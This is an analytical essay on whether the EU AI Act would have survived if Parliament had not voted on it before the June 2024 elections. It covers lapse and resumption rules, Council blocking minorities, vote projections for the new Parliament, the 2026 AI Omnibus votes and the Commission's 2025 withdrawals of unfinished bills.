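# Would the EU AI Act have survived past the 2024 European Parliament elections?

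## The election deadline and what missing it would have meant

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, the European Parliament adopted the text in March 2024, three months before the European elections of 6–9 June, and the Act entered into force on 1 August. Negotiators hurried to finish before the elections because a bill still open in June would have gone to a new Parliament and, a few months later, a new Commission. Several people close to the talks worried about what they would do with it.

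The Act sorts AI systems by the risk that their use carries. Eunews' *Spanish presidency wants to close the European AI Act trilogues today* (2023) outlined the risk levels on the eve of the deal. The Act places no duties on the lowest-risk systems, such as spam filters and AI in video games. Chatbots are one level up and have light duties. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or assists in surgery, must meet strict requirements. The Act bans uses at the highest level, including government "social scoring" of citizens. Separate duties cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT. The Commission's first draft barely mentioned these models. Parliament added them after ChatGPT appeared, and disagreement over them nearly made the talks fail.

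### From proposal to law

Only the Commission, the EU's executive, could propose the Act. The Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, made up of national ministers, then both had to approve an identical text, according to the European Parliament's *Handbook on the Ordinary Legislative Procedure* (2020). The procedure allows up to three readings, but the institutions often settle a bill during the first. Parliament and the Council each fix an opening position, their negotiators meet the Commission in closed three-way talks called trilogues, and both then vote on the result. Brando Benifei of Italy and Dragoș Tudorache of Romania negotiated the AI Act for Parliament as its rapporteurs, the members in charge of the bill. The government holding the Council's six-month presidency negotiated for the Council. That was Spain until the end of 2023 and Belgium from January 2024, with Hungary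 due to take over in July.

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, and the Council agreed its opening position on 6 December 2022, according to the Council of the European Union's *Timeline*. Parliament adopted its own position on 14 June 2023. The trilogues ended with a provisional deal on the night of 8–9 December 2023, after three days of talks. The governments' ambassadors in Brussels approved the finished text on 2 February 2024. Parliament adopted it on 13 March by a large majority, and the Council gave its final approval on 21 May.

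Of those steps, only Parliament's vote had to come before the election, since the Council does not dissolve when Parliament does. The old Parliament's last plenary session ran from 22 to 25 April. The negotiators therefore had some time to spare in December, though much of the press covered those talks as a last chance. Parliament voted 95 days after the deal. At that pace, a deal struck as late as 21 January would still have come to a vote on 25 April.

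Kai Zenner, who was following the trilogues as head of office to the German member Axel Voss, described a tighter schedule in November 2023. Zenner told a conference of the privacy professionals' association IAPP (2023) that the last available slot for a trilogue was the first week of February. But Zenner considered 6 December the real deadline, because translators and lawyer-linguists (the staff who check that a law means the same thing in every official language) needed the weeks in between.

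Parliament seems to have been able to get around that bottleneck by voting first and correcting the wording afterwards. In September 2024 the new Parliament approved corrections to some 20 legislative files that the old one had voted on before the election (Ferguson and Sochacka, 2024, *Plenary round-up*). Other bills also ran later than the AI Act. At the end of March 2024, several finished trilogue deals, including those on packaging and lorry emissions, still awaited a vote in one of the two April sessions (Eunews, 2024). Slipping from December into January would probably have done the AI Act little harm. The remaining question is what a delay past early February would have done.

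### What happens to an unfinished bill

Under Rule 240 of the rules of procedure in force during the negotiations (European Parliament, 2023), all of Parliament's unfinished business lapses at the end of the last session before an election. (The provision has been Rule 250 since July 2024.) If still unfinished, the AI Act would have lapsed on 25 April 2024.

The lapse is provisional, and *Unfinished business from the ninth term* (Grošek, 2024), a note for Parliament's research service, describes how a file can be resumed. Once the new Parliament has set up its committees, the chair of the committee chairs' conference asks each committee which old files it has inherited and what it wants done with them. A committee can ask to resume work, or ask the Commission to modify or withdraw the proposal. The Commission and the Council can also make requests. The Conference of Presidents, which consists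 of Parliament's President and the leaders of the political groups, then decides file by file. The rule does not require a vote of the full Parliament. The President then informs the Commission and the Council of the decisions.

This takes months. After the 2019 election, the letter to the committees went out on 24 July and the group leaders decided on 16 October. In 2024, Parliament's President, Roberta Metsola, sent the decision to the Council of the European Union on 6 November, in a letter the Council circulated as *European Parliament – Unfinished business* (2024). An AI Act that missed April would have waited about half a year before formal negotiations could resume.

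Group leaders appear to resume unfinished files readily. In 2019 they revived 37 ordinary legislative files that had not completed a first reading, and asked the Commission to withdraw 12 proposals. Metsola's 2024 list of ordinary files to resume has nearly sixty entries, including a 2004 file on trade with northern Cyprus and a companion bill to the AI Act on liability for harm that AI systems cause. In February 2024 the members handling a long-stalled reform of social security coordination even broke off their discussions and chose to rely on Rule 240, Agence Europe reported.

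Only Parliament's own work lapses at the end of a parliamentary term. The EU treaties contain no procedure for bills left over at that point, so the Commission's proposal would have remained pending and the Council's position of December 2022 would have remained in place. The Commission could have changed its proposal, as it may at any time until the Council has acted.

### Why the June 2023 vote gave no protection

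Parliament's June 2023 vote on the AI Act, by 499 to 28 with 93 abstentions, did not make the bill safe from all this, because the first reading stayed open. When Parliament adopts an amended bill, the President normally announces that the first reading is over. Under Rule 59(4), Parliament can instead keep it open by sending the bill back to committee for negotiations with the Council. According to the minutes, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act (vote)* (2023), Tudorache asked for this straight after the vote, and the chamber agreed. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the entry in its public register of bills, therefore lists the June decision as a "partial vote" at first reading.

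This was the usual way to open trilogues, but it left Parliament with only a negotiating mandate and no formal position. If Parliament had not held a final vote by the end of April, the file would have lapsed unless the new group leaders chose to resume it.

Had the AI Act missed the deadline, few other open files would have been at the same stage. Grošek counted about 174 ordinary legislative files open on 1 July 2024, around 60 of them at an early stage. An April press note, the European Parliament's *Pending draft legislation at the end of 9th term* (2024), gives a lower total of 119, presumably on a narrower definition, but breaks it down by stage. Parliament had closed its first reading on 52 of these files without a deal with the Council, 48 were in a preparatory phase, and 15 were in committee. Only 4 had a plenary mandate and an open first reading, as the AI Act would have had.

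Parliament could have protected the bill as it did the 52 closed files, by adopting a formal first-reading position that would survive the election. If trilogues had been failing in the spring of 2024, the rapporteurs could have brought the bill back to the floor in April, without a deal, for Parliament to adopt its own version. CEC European Managers' *Pending legislation at the end of 9th term* (2024), a briefing by a managers' association, marks the closed files as "legally binding" and the rest as subject to a decision by the group leaders in the autumn. Parliament adopted a first-reading position on the toy safety regulation before the election, and its internal market committee used that position as its mandate when it opened talks with the Council in September 2024.

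Closing the first reading would also have changed how many votes Parliament later needed to reject or amend the Act. After the first reading, the Council adopts its own position, and Parliament has three months, or four with an extension, to consider it at second reading. Rejecting or amending the Council's text then takes a majority of all members, which is 361 votes in the new 720-seat Parliament, regardless of turnout. If nobody proposes a rejection or an amendment, the text passes without a vote. The Act could therefore have passed a hostile Parliament if its opponents had been too disorganised to gather 361 votes.

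The protection is incomplete. After an election, Rule 61 lets a committee have the President ask the Commission to submit the proposal again, if the group leaders think it desirable. Even if that does not happen, the President can lift the usual limits on second-reading amendments because there has been an election. Acting alone would also have been politically awkward for Parliament, because it could only have adopted a text that the Council had not accepted, and the two sides would have entered the next term with their disagreements in writing.

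Negotiators could also have reached a deal but missed the last plenary. The new Parliament could then have resumed the file and voted on the agreed text as a package. Rule 59(3) gives such a package priority and a single vote. It also lets a political group propose voting on amendments first, and if Parliament agrees, members can then change parts of the deal. A finished deal would have been much harder to change than a text still under negotiation, but it would not have bound the new members.

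### France, Germany and Italy

The deadline was most likely to be missed because of the Council. In early November 2023 Zenner still listed the rules on foundation models (then the common term for general-purpose models) as settled, with a two-tier scheme and "very basic obligations". That agreement broke down days later. At a technical meeting on 10 November, several large countries, including France and Germany, asked for the whole approach to be withdrawn, and Parliament's representatives walked out, according to a December report by the IAPP (2023). In a joint paper, France, Germany and Italy proposed self-regulation through codes of conduct instead. Observers attributed the change in position to two developers, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which the three governments hoped would compete with American companies.

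With the Spanish presidency mediating, negotiators had provisional terms by the early hours of 7 December, 22 hours into the talks. The Commission would keep a list of models that posed a "systemic risk", and developers of general-purpose models would publish summaries of their training content. Disagreement over police use of facial recognition held up the deal for another two days.

Some member states kept resisting the AI Act after the deal was reached. In January 2024, France wanted to reopen the trilogue and Germany was pressing for terms friendlier to business, according to press reports cited by the law firm Pinsent Masons in *Why EU lawmakers won't allow the AI Act to fall*. Italy and Austria were also said to favour looser rules on general-purpose models.

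A law like this one needs a qualified majority in the Council of the European Union, meaning at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. To block the bill, opponents therefore needed to represent more than 35% of the population. The treaties also require a blocking group to include at least four states, so that three big countries cannot hold up the other 24. *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2022/2518* (2022) gives the official population shares that applied during 2023, and *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2023/2827* (2023) gives those that applied from January 2024.

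| Opposing states | Share in 2023 | Share in 2024 | Enough to block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 47.07% | 47.08% | No: one state short |
| Germany, France, Italy, Austria | 49.07% | 49.10% | Yes |
| Germany, France, Austria | 35.75% | 35.85% | No: one state short |
| France, Italy, Austria | 30.48% | 30.38% | No: short on both counts |

Germany, France and Italy had more than enough population for a blocking minority but needed a fourth member state, even one as small as Malta, with 0.12% of the EU's population. Austria's reported doubts gave them a blocking minority on paper. Germany was the group's most important member. Without it, France, Italy and Austria would have needed almost another 5% of the EU's population, which in practice meant Spain, Poland or a handful of smaller states.

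It is much less clear whether these four governments would have voted together. They shared a preference for lighter rules, but that did not mean they would vote down a flagship law, and an unnamed EU official told Politico that other member states did not share the French, German and Italian view. The ambassadors approved the text on 2 February. Pinsent Masons had expected them to, reasoning that the institutions agreed on the vast majority of the text and that a few targeted changes would satisfy France and Germany.

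The European election would not have changed these sums, because it does not change national governments, but it might have changed their incentives. In February 2024, a government that blocked the Act would have taken the blame for losing it before the election. By the autumn, the deadline would have passed and much of the pressure to settle would have gone.

### What people expected at the time

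In May 2023, Tudorache was already stressing in an interview with Agence Europe, *Despite “major battles” ahead*, that the negotiations had to finish before the end of the parliamentary term. At the start of December, the rapporteur said the coming trilogue might be the last, but there was "equally chance that we would still need more time to negotiate".

Most of the forecasts from those weeks concern delay. Zenner put the odds of finishing before the election at 50-50, with more than 100 lines of text still open, and thought that a miss would push the Act to early 2025. Nick Reiners, a technology analyst at the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, told the Associated Press there was a "small chance but growing chance" of missing the election. According to the AP report, which Euronews carried as *The EU's AI Act* (2023), a late bill would go on hold until new EU leaders took office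 later in 2024. The IAPP's December report put the delay at a year or more. The group leaders' decision came only in November 2024, so Zenner's estimate of early 2025 looks optimistic unless the bill had very little left to negotiate.

Others feared that the Act would be reopened after the elections and come back as a different law. A second Associated Press story, The Christian Science Monitor's *EU leaders in a race against time* (2023), raised the possibility that the legislation would "go in a different direction as new leaders take office". Charlie Hawes of the law firm Bristows pointed to new commissioners, a Parliament of possibly very different make-up, and a Hungarian presidency of the Council. The Hungarian presidency mattered less than it seemed, since it ended in December 2024 and a file resumed in November would have passed to Poland within weeks. Pinsent Masons worried about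 newly elected members "reopening, rather than ratifying" the text. It also warned, as the others did not, that individual countries might pass their own AI laws during a long delay, leaving companies to deal with different rules in different countries.

Nobody in the Euronews story predicted that the bill would collapse, although the headline was about whether it could "fall at the last hurdle". Zenner, Reiners, Hawes and Pinsent Masons didn't predict it either. Zenner and Tudorache were taking part in the negotiations, so warning that time was running out was also a way to press the other side to compromise. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who was not part of the negotiations, rated the chances of a December deal as "pretty high", partly because every negotiator wanted a political win. Almost all the forecasts were about whether the deadline would be met, and none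 gave a probability that the Act would survive if it was missed.

If Parliament had missed the April vote, the Act would automatically have been delayed. Reopening the text would have taken a majority in the new Parliament, or governments in the Council that wanted to use the extra time. The Act would have collapsed only if group leaders had declined to resume work on it, the full Parliament had voted it down, four or more governments had blocked it, or the Commission had withdrawn its proposal.

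## Whether the Parliament elected in June 2024 would have passed the Act

The June 2024 election moved the European Parliament to the right but left the centre with a majority. Three groups had usually formed the majority in the old Parliament: the European People's Party (EPP) on the centre right, the Socialists and Democrats (S&D) on the centre left, and the liberals of Renew Europe. Together they fell from 417 of 705 seats to 401 of 720. The seat counts come from *Europe after the elections*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank.

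| Group | What it is | April 2024 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | Far-left, post-communist and protest parties | 37 | 46 |
| S&D | Centre-left social democrats | 139 | 136 |
| Greens/EFA | Greens, with some regionalists and federalists | 71 | 53 |
| Renew Europe | Liberals and centrists, including Emmanuel Macron's party | 102 | 77 |
| EPP | Centre-right, the group of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen | 176 | 188 |
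| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | National conservatives, including Giorgia Meloni's party | 69 | 78 |
| Patriots for Europe (in April, Identity and Democracy) | Far right, including France's National Rally | 49 | 84 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (ESN) | Far right, mostly Alternative for Germany | – | 25 |
| Non-attached | Members of no group | 62 | 32 |

One Spanish seat was vacant in July, so the last column adds up to 719. The Patriots took in most of the old Identity and Democracy group (ID), along with Hungary's Fidesz, the Czech party ANO (from Renew) and Spain's Vox (from the ECR).

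The middle of the chamber moved from Renew to the EPP, and S&D could no longer build a majority without the EPP. The four groups to the EPP's left held 349 seats in the old Parliament, almost half of the total, and 312 in the new one.

Some observers had expected a bigger shift. Chatham House's *How will gains by the far right affect the European Parliament* (2024) noted that far-right parties came first in only five countries, disagreed about Ukraine and public spending, and had often missed votes. A Euronews report carried by Nordot described the EPP, the ECR and ID as broadly preferring investment to regulation on technology. Alexandre de Streel, who directs digital research at the think tank CERRE, told Euronews that the ECR and ID favoured national champions, while the EPP welcomed innovation "from wherever it comes". He also saw divisions within the hard-right and far-right groups over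 technology and much else.

Writing for the think tank CEPA, Kayvan Hazemi-Jebelli of the Chamber of Progress, an American technology industry association, expected politicians to be wary of "dramatically increasing intervention in the digital economy" and to concentrate on enforcing existing laws. Parliament had already adopted the AI Act by then, but an unfinished Act would have been a new intervention.

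Many of the people who had negotiated the bill returned to Parliament after the election. Nordot named Axel Voss of the EPP, the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak, the German liberal Svenja Hahn and Brando Benifei, one of the two rapporteurs, among them. The other rapporteur, Dragoș Tudorache, was not on his party's list of candidates and left Parliament. A revived bill would have needed a new co-rapporteur, but enough of the old team remained to resume the negotiations.

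### The March 2024 vote on the new seats

Support for the Act grew from 80% of those voting in June 2023, when Parliament adopted its negotiating position, to 85% in March 2024, when it approved the final text by 523 to 46, with 49 abstentions. The projection below takes each group's rate of support from the European Parliament's roll call for the March vote and applies it to the group's seats after the election. It assumes that everyone votes, and gives the Patriots and ESN the rate of the old ID group.

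| Group | For, against, abstained in March 2024 | Share in favour | New seats | Projected votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 153, 1, 4 | 97% | 188 | 182 |
| S&D | 129, 0, 1 | 99% | 136 | 135 |
| Renew | 80, 2, 7 | 90% | 77 | 69 |
| Greens/EFA | 58, 6, 0 | 91% | 53 | 48 |
| ECR | 38, 8, 13 | 64% | 78 | 50 |
| ID (now Patriots and ESN) | 41, 1, 11 | 77% | 109 | 84 |
| Non-attached | 20, 7, 9 | 56% | 32 | 18 |
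| The Left | 4, 21, 4 | 14% | 46 | 6 |

The total is about 590 in favour and 60 against, with some 65 abstentions. Support is 82%, barely lower than in March 2024, because most of the right had voted for the Act. Surprisingly, more than three-quarters of ID's voting members backed it, although Euronews described the group as opposed to any digital regulation decided at EU level. The Left cast nearly half of the votes against.

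This projection is least certain for the right-wing groups. Members who supported a finished deal in March 2024 might not have supported an unfinished bill that autumn, and the new recruits to the Patriots had no voting record as members of ID. But the Act would still have passed, by about 386 votes to 321, if the EPP, S&D and Renew had voted at the same rates as in March and every other member had voted against it, including the Greens, who had mostly supported it.

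At first reading, a bill needs only a majority of the votes cast, according to the European Parliament's minutes of the June 2023 vote. Abstentions do not count. If every other member had been present and voted against the Act, the centre groups could still have won with 41 of their members voting against it, by 360 to 359, or with 82 abstaining. If the Greens had voted with them, they could have lost 94 members to the other side.

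Losses on that scale could realistically have come only from the EPP. If the EPP had joined the ECR, the Patriots and ESN in opposing the Act, the four groups would have had 375 votes to everyone else's 344. But only one EPP member voted against the Act in March 2024, and the election added only a dozen seats to the group. It would have taken a much larger change than the election to move the EPP to outright opposition within a year.

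### A law, or this law

The same low threshold would have made the text easier to change, because amendments at first reading also need only a majority of the votes cast. The election gave the EPP a second way to reach that majority. Before it, the EPP, the ECR and ID had 294 seats between them, well short of half. Afterwards, the EPP and the three groups to its right had 375, though at full attendance 16 defections would have been enough to remove that majority. The EPP also needed all three partners, since the total drops to 350 without ESN and to 266 with the ECR alone.

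According to the Elcano Royal Institute, the centre groups continued to refuse to cooperate with the Patriots and ESN, but not with the ECR. That made a negotiated alliance with either group unlikely in 2024, though both could still vote for an EPP amendment they liked. Chatham House noted that the EPP had already been seeking closer ties with the ECR.

The June 2023 votes give some idea of what the EPP would have wanted to change. Parliament's committees had agreed on a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places. The EPP had accepted a compromise that let police search recorded footage with a court's permission, but then surprised the other groups by tabling amendments against the ban on live use. *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023) reported that the EPP wanted to let police use the technology to search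 for missing people, prevent terrorist attacks and find criminals wanted under a European arrest warrant. Parliament kept the ban by 335 votes to 235. It also voted 327 to 233 against an EPP recital (a passage explaining a law's reasons) stating that the benefits could sometimes outweigh the risks.

Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position* described the dispute as one between the EPP and the four groups to its left. The 335 votes for the ban equal 96% of the roughly 349 seats those four groups held, and the 235 votes on the other side equal 80% of the combined seats of the EPP, the ECR and ID. At the same rates, the Parliament elected in 2024 would have split almost exactly in half, with about 300 votes on each side, erasing the earlier majority of 100. This estimate is crude because it uses the seat numbers of April 2024, leaves out the non-attached members and treats the groups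 as blocs, which they probably were not. The ECR's manifesto opposed proposals to "de-anonymise the internet", so some of its members may have disliked live facial recognition too.

Other biometric clauses passed by smaller margins. *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023), by the digital rights network EDRi, puts the majorities in these votes at between 38 and 94, a slightly lower range than the facial recognition result implies. The old Parliament also rejected a ban on automated behavioural surveillance in public by 306 votes to 277, according to *Historic vote* (2023), a press release by Patrick Breyer, a Pirate Party member who had wanted the ban.

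Losing the complete ban would have mattered less than it might appear from these numbers, because Parliament gave it up anyway. The final Act lets police use live facial recognition to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent terrorist attacks and to find suspects in serious crimes, normally with prior authorisation. That is close to what the EPP had asked for in June 2023. The governments wanted even wider exceptions, and a Parliament that already accepted exceptions in principle would have had less reason to resist. The issue, which prolonged negotiations by two days in December 2023, might have been easier to settle a year later, on terms more favourable to the police.

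The bans that Parliament added and kept were more at risk. They include bans on emotion recognition at work and in schools, and on the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build databases. It isn't clear that the EPP would have tried to remove them, since its best-known amendments dealt with facial recognition. The safeguards for fundamental rights and the environment were also at risk. Greens/EFA's *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023) credited the Greens with winning them, and the Greens lost a quarter of their seats.

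The rules for general-purpose AI models had much more secure support in Parliament. In the debate before the June 2023 vote, Tudorache said there was "a consensus within all the political groups" on generative AI, according to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying*. The serious opposition to those rules came from governments. EPP speakers in the same debate did not argue against having a law. Jeroen Lenaers called the Commission's original proposal "very balanced", and Voss wanted negotiators to remove overlaps with other legislation. Benifei said after the vote that a very large majority of the EPP had supported the whole text, despite losing on facial recognition. For most of the group, the alternative to Parliament's version was therefore probably a law closer to the Commission's proposal, with fewer bans and less overlap.

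### How the new Parliament voted on the AI Omnibus

The new Parliament voted on the AI Act after the Commission proposed to amend it through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus postpones the duties for high-risk systems and bans AI tools that produce fake nude images of real people. Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026) reports that the Left, the Greens and S&D had asked for a plenary vote before negotiations began. It explains the large majority as a trade in which groups close to industry got more time and simpler procedures, and groups concerned with rights kept the safeguards on sensitive data and the registration of AI systems.

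At least 40 or so of the 569 votes in that majority must have come from the three groups on the right, the ECR, the Patriots and ESN, because all the other members numbered only about 525. The ECR had already supported the text in committee, though its negotiator Piotr Müller called the vote "a step forward, but only a partial one" in the ECR Group's *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns*.

By the final vote on 16 June, much of this support had gone. Parliament approved the deal with the Council by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* shows that 135 of the abstentions came from the three groups to the EPP's right: 62 from the ECR, 51 from the Patriots and all 22 ESN members who voted. In *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, Pisonero Hernández reports Müller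 saying that the ECR would abstain because the deal did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development. The Patriots, ESN and Renew made the same complaint about simplification, but 57 of Renew's 68 voting members supported the deal.

Some members of the centre groups dissented, mostly French ones. Szczepanski (2026) reported in *AI Omnibus* that the French delegations in Renew and S&D largely abstained. Each delegation had 13 members after the election. Even if all 26 had abstained on the AI Act in 2024, the centre groups could have absorbed the loss three times over.

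None of this shows directly how members would have voted on an unfinished AI Act. Rejecting the Omnibus would have kept the Act as it stood, with its earlier deadlines, while rejecting the Act in 2024 would have meant no EU law on AI at all. Members who disliked the Act therefore had a good reason to support the Omnibus, and those who liked the Act had a reason to oppose it. Most of The Left's members voted against both the Act and the Omnibus. Like the Greens, they saw no need to reopen the Act in 2026 and accused the EU of having "yielded to blackmail". Most Greens still voted for the deal. Both groups welcomed its ban on fake nudes, which must have made the package harder to reject.

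The Omnibus is better evidence about the EPP's choice of partners. In June 2026 the EPP could have tried to loosen the Act further with the groups to its right, which wanted this, but 167 of its 168 voting members supported the deal with the centre. The Patriots' motion to reject the agreement failed by 468 votes to 135, with 51 abstentions, and the ECR's amendments never came to a vote because a majority had already backed the compromise. The EPP was defending a deal it had helped to negotiate, and it would not yet have had such a deal on an unfinished AI Act in autumn 2024. Still, the group settled for a delay and limited changes that S&D could also accept, even though a right-wing majority was available.

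## How the new Commission treated bills left unfinished at the election

Parliament could have resumed and passed an unfinished AI Act only if the Commission had not withdrawn its proposal. Ursula von der Leyen, who had promised a law on AI before first becoming Commission President in 2019, won a second term in July 2024. Her new Commission took office on 1 December, a few weeks after Parliament's group leaders had chosen which unfinished bills to resume. The Commission could have withdrawn almost any of those bills, and it had promised simpler rules and less bureaucracy.

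### The competitiveness agenda

Much of the new programme came from Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former Italian prime minister. Von der Leyen had asked him in September 2023 for a report on how Europe could compete, and he delivered it a year later, about a month after the AI Act entered into force. Many of the report's recommendations went into von der Leyen's political guidelines and the letters assigning each commissioner's tasks, according to the European Commission's web page *The future of European competitiveness*.

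Draghi counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) quotes his warning that "excessive regulatory and administrative burden can hinder the ease of doing business". He complained that the AI Act overlapped in unclear ways with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. He also objected to the Act's extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, "a threshold which some state-of-the-art models already exceed". He thought such burdens fell hardest on small companies.

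The Italian news agency ANSA (2024) reported that Draghi criticized these two laws most sharply. But he did not ask the EU to repeal the AI Act, and Lawfare noted that his report did not oppose digital regulation outright. A year later, Draghi called for a pause in the Act's high-risk rules, as Markeviciute (2025) reported for Euronews.

If the Act had still been a bill, Draghi's report would have appeared while Parliament's committees were deciding which unfinished bills to keep. France, Germany and Italy could have cited it throughout the autumn to support their position on general-purpose models if those rules had still been in dispute.

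Von der Leyen told every commissioner to cut red tape. In the Centre for European Reform's *Implementing the AI Act*, Zach Meyers concluded that the EU should first clarify its existing technology laws and be cautious about adding more. An unfinished AI Act would have been one of those additional laws.

Henna Virkkunen, the Finnish EPP politician who became the commissioner in charge of technology, took a similar position before her confirmation. In *Questionnaire to the Commissioner-designate*, she promised Parliament "a Union that cuts red tape" and wanted the EU to consider, before proposing new rules, whether better enforcement of existing ones would be enough. She also promised "timely and predictable implementation" of the AI Act, which she praised for creating one clear set of rules across the member states while leaving room for innovation.

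Von der Leyen gave the same defence at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. In remarks quoted by the IAPP, she said the purpose of the Act was to provide "one single set of safety rules across the European Union" instead of 27 national ones, and that safety was "in the interest of business". She added that "we have to cut red tape". Both women were defending a law already in force, which takes less political effort than passing a bill. But the argument about 27 sets of rules applies at least as well to a bill.

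### The power to withdraw a bill

The commissioners decide together whether to withdraw a proposal, and they can do so until the Council acts. In the ordinary legislative procedure, the Council acts when it adopts a formal first-reading position or, after a deal in trilogue, the law itself. The Council's December 2022 opening position on the AI Act was only a negotiating mandate, so the Commission could have withdrawn the bill at any point before the Council's final vote.

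The Court of Justice set limits on this power in *Council v Commission* (case C-409/13), decided in April 2015. Two years earlier, the Commission had withdrawn a bill on emergency loans to countries outside the EU. The bill would have let the Commission approve individual loans, but Parliament and the Council had agreed to require a separate law for each one. The Council sued and lost, as the judges accepted that the Commission may withdraw a bill when the planned amendments would distort it so badly that it could no longer achieve its purpose.

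They also held that the Commission cannot use withdrawal as a veto. It must explain its reasons to Parliament and the Council and, if either sues, support them with convincing evidence or arguments. It must also cooperate sincerely with both institutions, which in practice means warning them in time that it may withdraw a bill.

These limits would have given a nearly finished AI Act some protection. If Parliament and the Council had been close to agreement, the Commission could hardly have justified withdrawing the bill on the grounds that no agreement was in sight. It could have argued that the rules for general-purpose models distorted its 2021 proposal, but its own officials had helped to negotiate those rules. A badly stalled bill would have been much easier to withdraw. In the 2015 case, Parliament and the Council had agreed, so the judgment offers less guidance on how strong the Commission's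 reasons must be when the two have not. Challenging a withdrawal in court would also have been slow, as the Council waited almost two years for the 2015 judgment.

### The withdrawals of February 2025

In November 2024, Parliament asked to resume work on two digital bills that the Commission dropped three months later. One was the AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022 to help people claim compensation for harm caused by AI systems. The other was the ePrivacy Regulation, proposed in 2017 to protect the confidentiality of electronic communications and replace the 2002 rules behind today's cookie banners. Both were joint legislative priorities of the EU institutions for 2023–2024, according to a list circulated by the Council of the European Union.

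The Commission announced the withdrawals in its 2025 work programme, adopted on 11 February, and gave its reasons in the annexes (European Commission, *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025*, 2025). For the AI Liability Directive, it cited "no foreseeable agreement" and said it would assess whether to make another proposal or take a different approach. It also expected no agreement on the ePrivacy Regulation and considered that proposal outdated.

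Few people were surprised when the Commission withdrew the ePrivacy Regulation after eight years of talks. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems told heise online that "a new start makes sense" (*EU Commission withdraws ePrivacy Regulation and AI Liability Directive*), but Parliament's negotiator, Birgit Sippel, called the withdrawal a missed opportunity.

The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive caused a bigger argument. Axel Voss, who was handling the bill for Parliament, told the IAPP that the likely explanation was "pressure from industry lobbyists" and that the Commission had "caved" to large technology companies. Other critics pointed to the timing. Lazaro Cabrera (2025) noted in *Europe's Deregulatory Turn Puts the AI Act at Risk* that the Commission dropped the bill on the evening of von der Leyen's remarks at the Paris summit. US Vice-President JD Vance had attacked European technology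 rules at the same summit. Virkkunen denied acting under American pressure. She told the Financial Times that the Commission wanted to cut bureaucracy and make Europe more competitive, a different reason from the one in the work programme.

A leaked draft of the annexes to the European Commission's *Commission work programme 2025* (2025) shows that the Commission decided late to withdraw the AI Liability Directive, which the draft still listed among the pending proposals. The Commission had planned instead to withdraw a bill on access to financial data because it was "not aligned with Commission's current objectives" and went against simplification. The final version kept the financial data bill and listed the AI Liability Directive for withdrawal.

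That reversal fits Voss's suspicion but doesn't prove it. The draft listed 28 withdrawals, with a note that more would follow, and the Commission then added 11 and removed two. The additions included an anti-discrimination bill from 2008 and a tax bill from 2011, which technology lobbyists had no obvious reason to target. Vance spoke on the day the Commission adopted the programme, so his speech probably changed little, though American complaints about EU technology rules were much older. Industry groups did want the liability bill withdrawn, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include large American technology companies, welcomed the decision.

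The draft also shows that the Commission was willing to consider withdrawing a bill simply because its priorities had changed. It did not give that reason for any of the 37 withdrawals in the final list. It described 15 of the proposals as obsolete and foresaw no agreement on the other 22.

### Old bills and recent ones

These two withdrawals are too few to show the Commission's general practice. Parliament's letter covers 107 bills under the ordinary procedure that Parliament wanted to resume or had already voted on at first reading. According to its final list, the Commission planned to withdraw 16 of them.

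| Bills in Parliament's letter | Number | Planned withdrawals, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First reading still open | 58 | 8 |
| First reading closed | 49 | 8 |
| Proposed before 2021 | 19 | 13 |
| Proposed in 2021 or later | 88 | 3 |

Closing the first reading would have kept the AI Act from lapsing in Parliament, but it made almost no difference to whether the new Commission planned to withdraw a bill. The Commission planned to withdraw 14% of the bills with an open first reading and 16% of those with a closed one.

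The age of a bill mattered far more. The AI Act dates from April 2021, which puts it among the 88 recent bills. The Commission planned to withdraw three of these. One was a migration bill whose contents had already become law as part of another regulation. The other two were the AI Liability Directive and a 2023 bill on standard essential patents, which a company must license to use a technical standard such as 5G.

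The withdrawal rate of 3 in 88 probably understates the risk the AI Act would have faced. Many of the 88 bills were uncontroversial, such as those on driving licences, the welfare of cats and dogs, and river traffic information. Both live bills that the Commission dropped would have placed new rules on technology companies and had drawn heavy lobbying. The February list was also only the first of the term. In October 2025, the European Commission's *Commission work programme 2026* announced another 25 withdrawals, with 111 proposals still pending.

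### What happened to nine contested bills

A smaller group of carried-over bills gives a better idea of how the AI Act might have fared. All nine in the table dealt with digital services, finance or consumer protection, and industry and its critics disagreed over most of them. The last column shows where each stood at the end of 2025.

| Bill | What it would do | Stage at the election | End of 2025 |
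|---|---|---|---|
| AI Liability Directive | Ease claims for harm caused by AI | First reading open, no position from Parliament or Council | Withdrawn |
| ePrivacy Regulation | Protect electronic communications | First reading open, trilogues stalled | Withdrawn |
| Standard essential patents | Regulate licensing of patents needed for standards | First reading closed | Withdrawn |
| GDPR enforcement rules | Speed up cross-border privacy cases | First reading open, plenary mandate | Adopted |
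| Toy safety | Tighten limits on chemicals and other hazards | First reading closed | Adopted |
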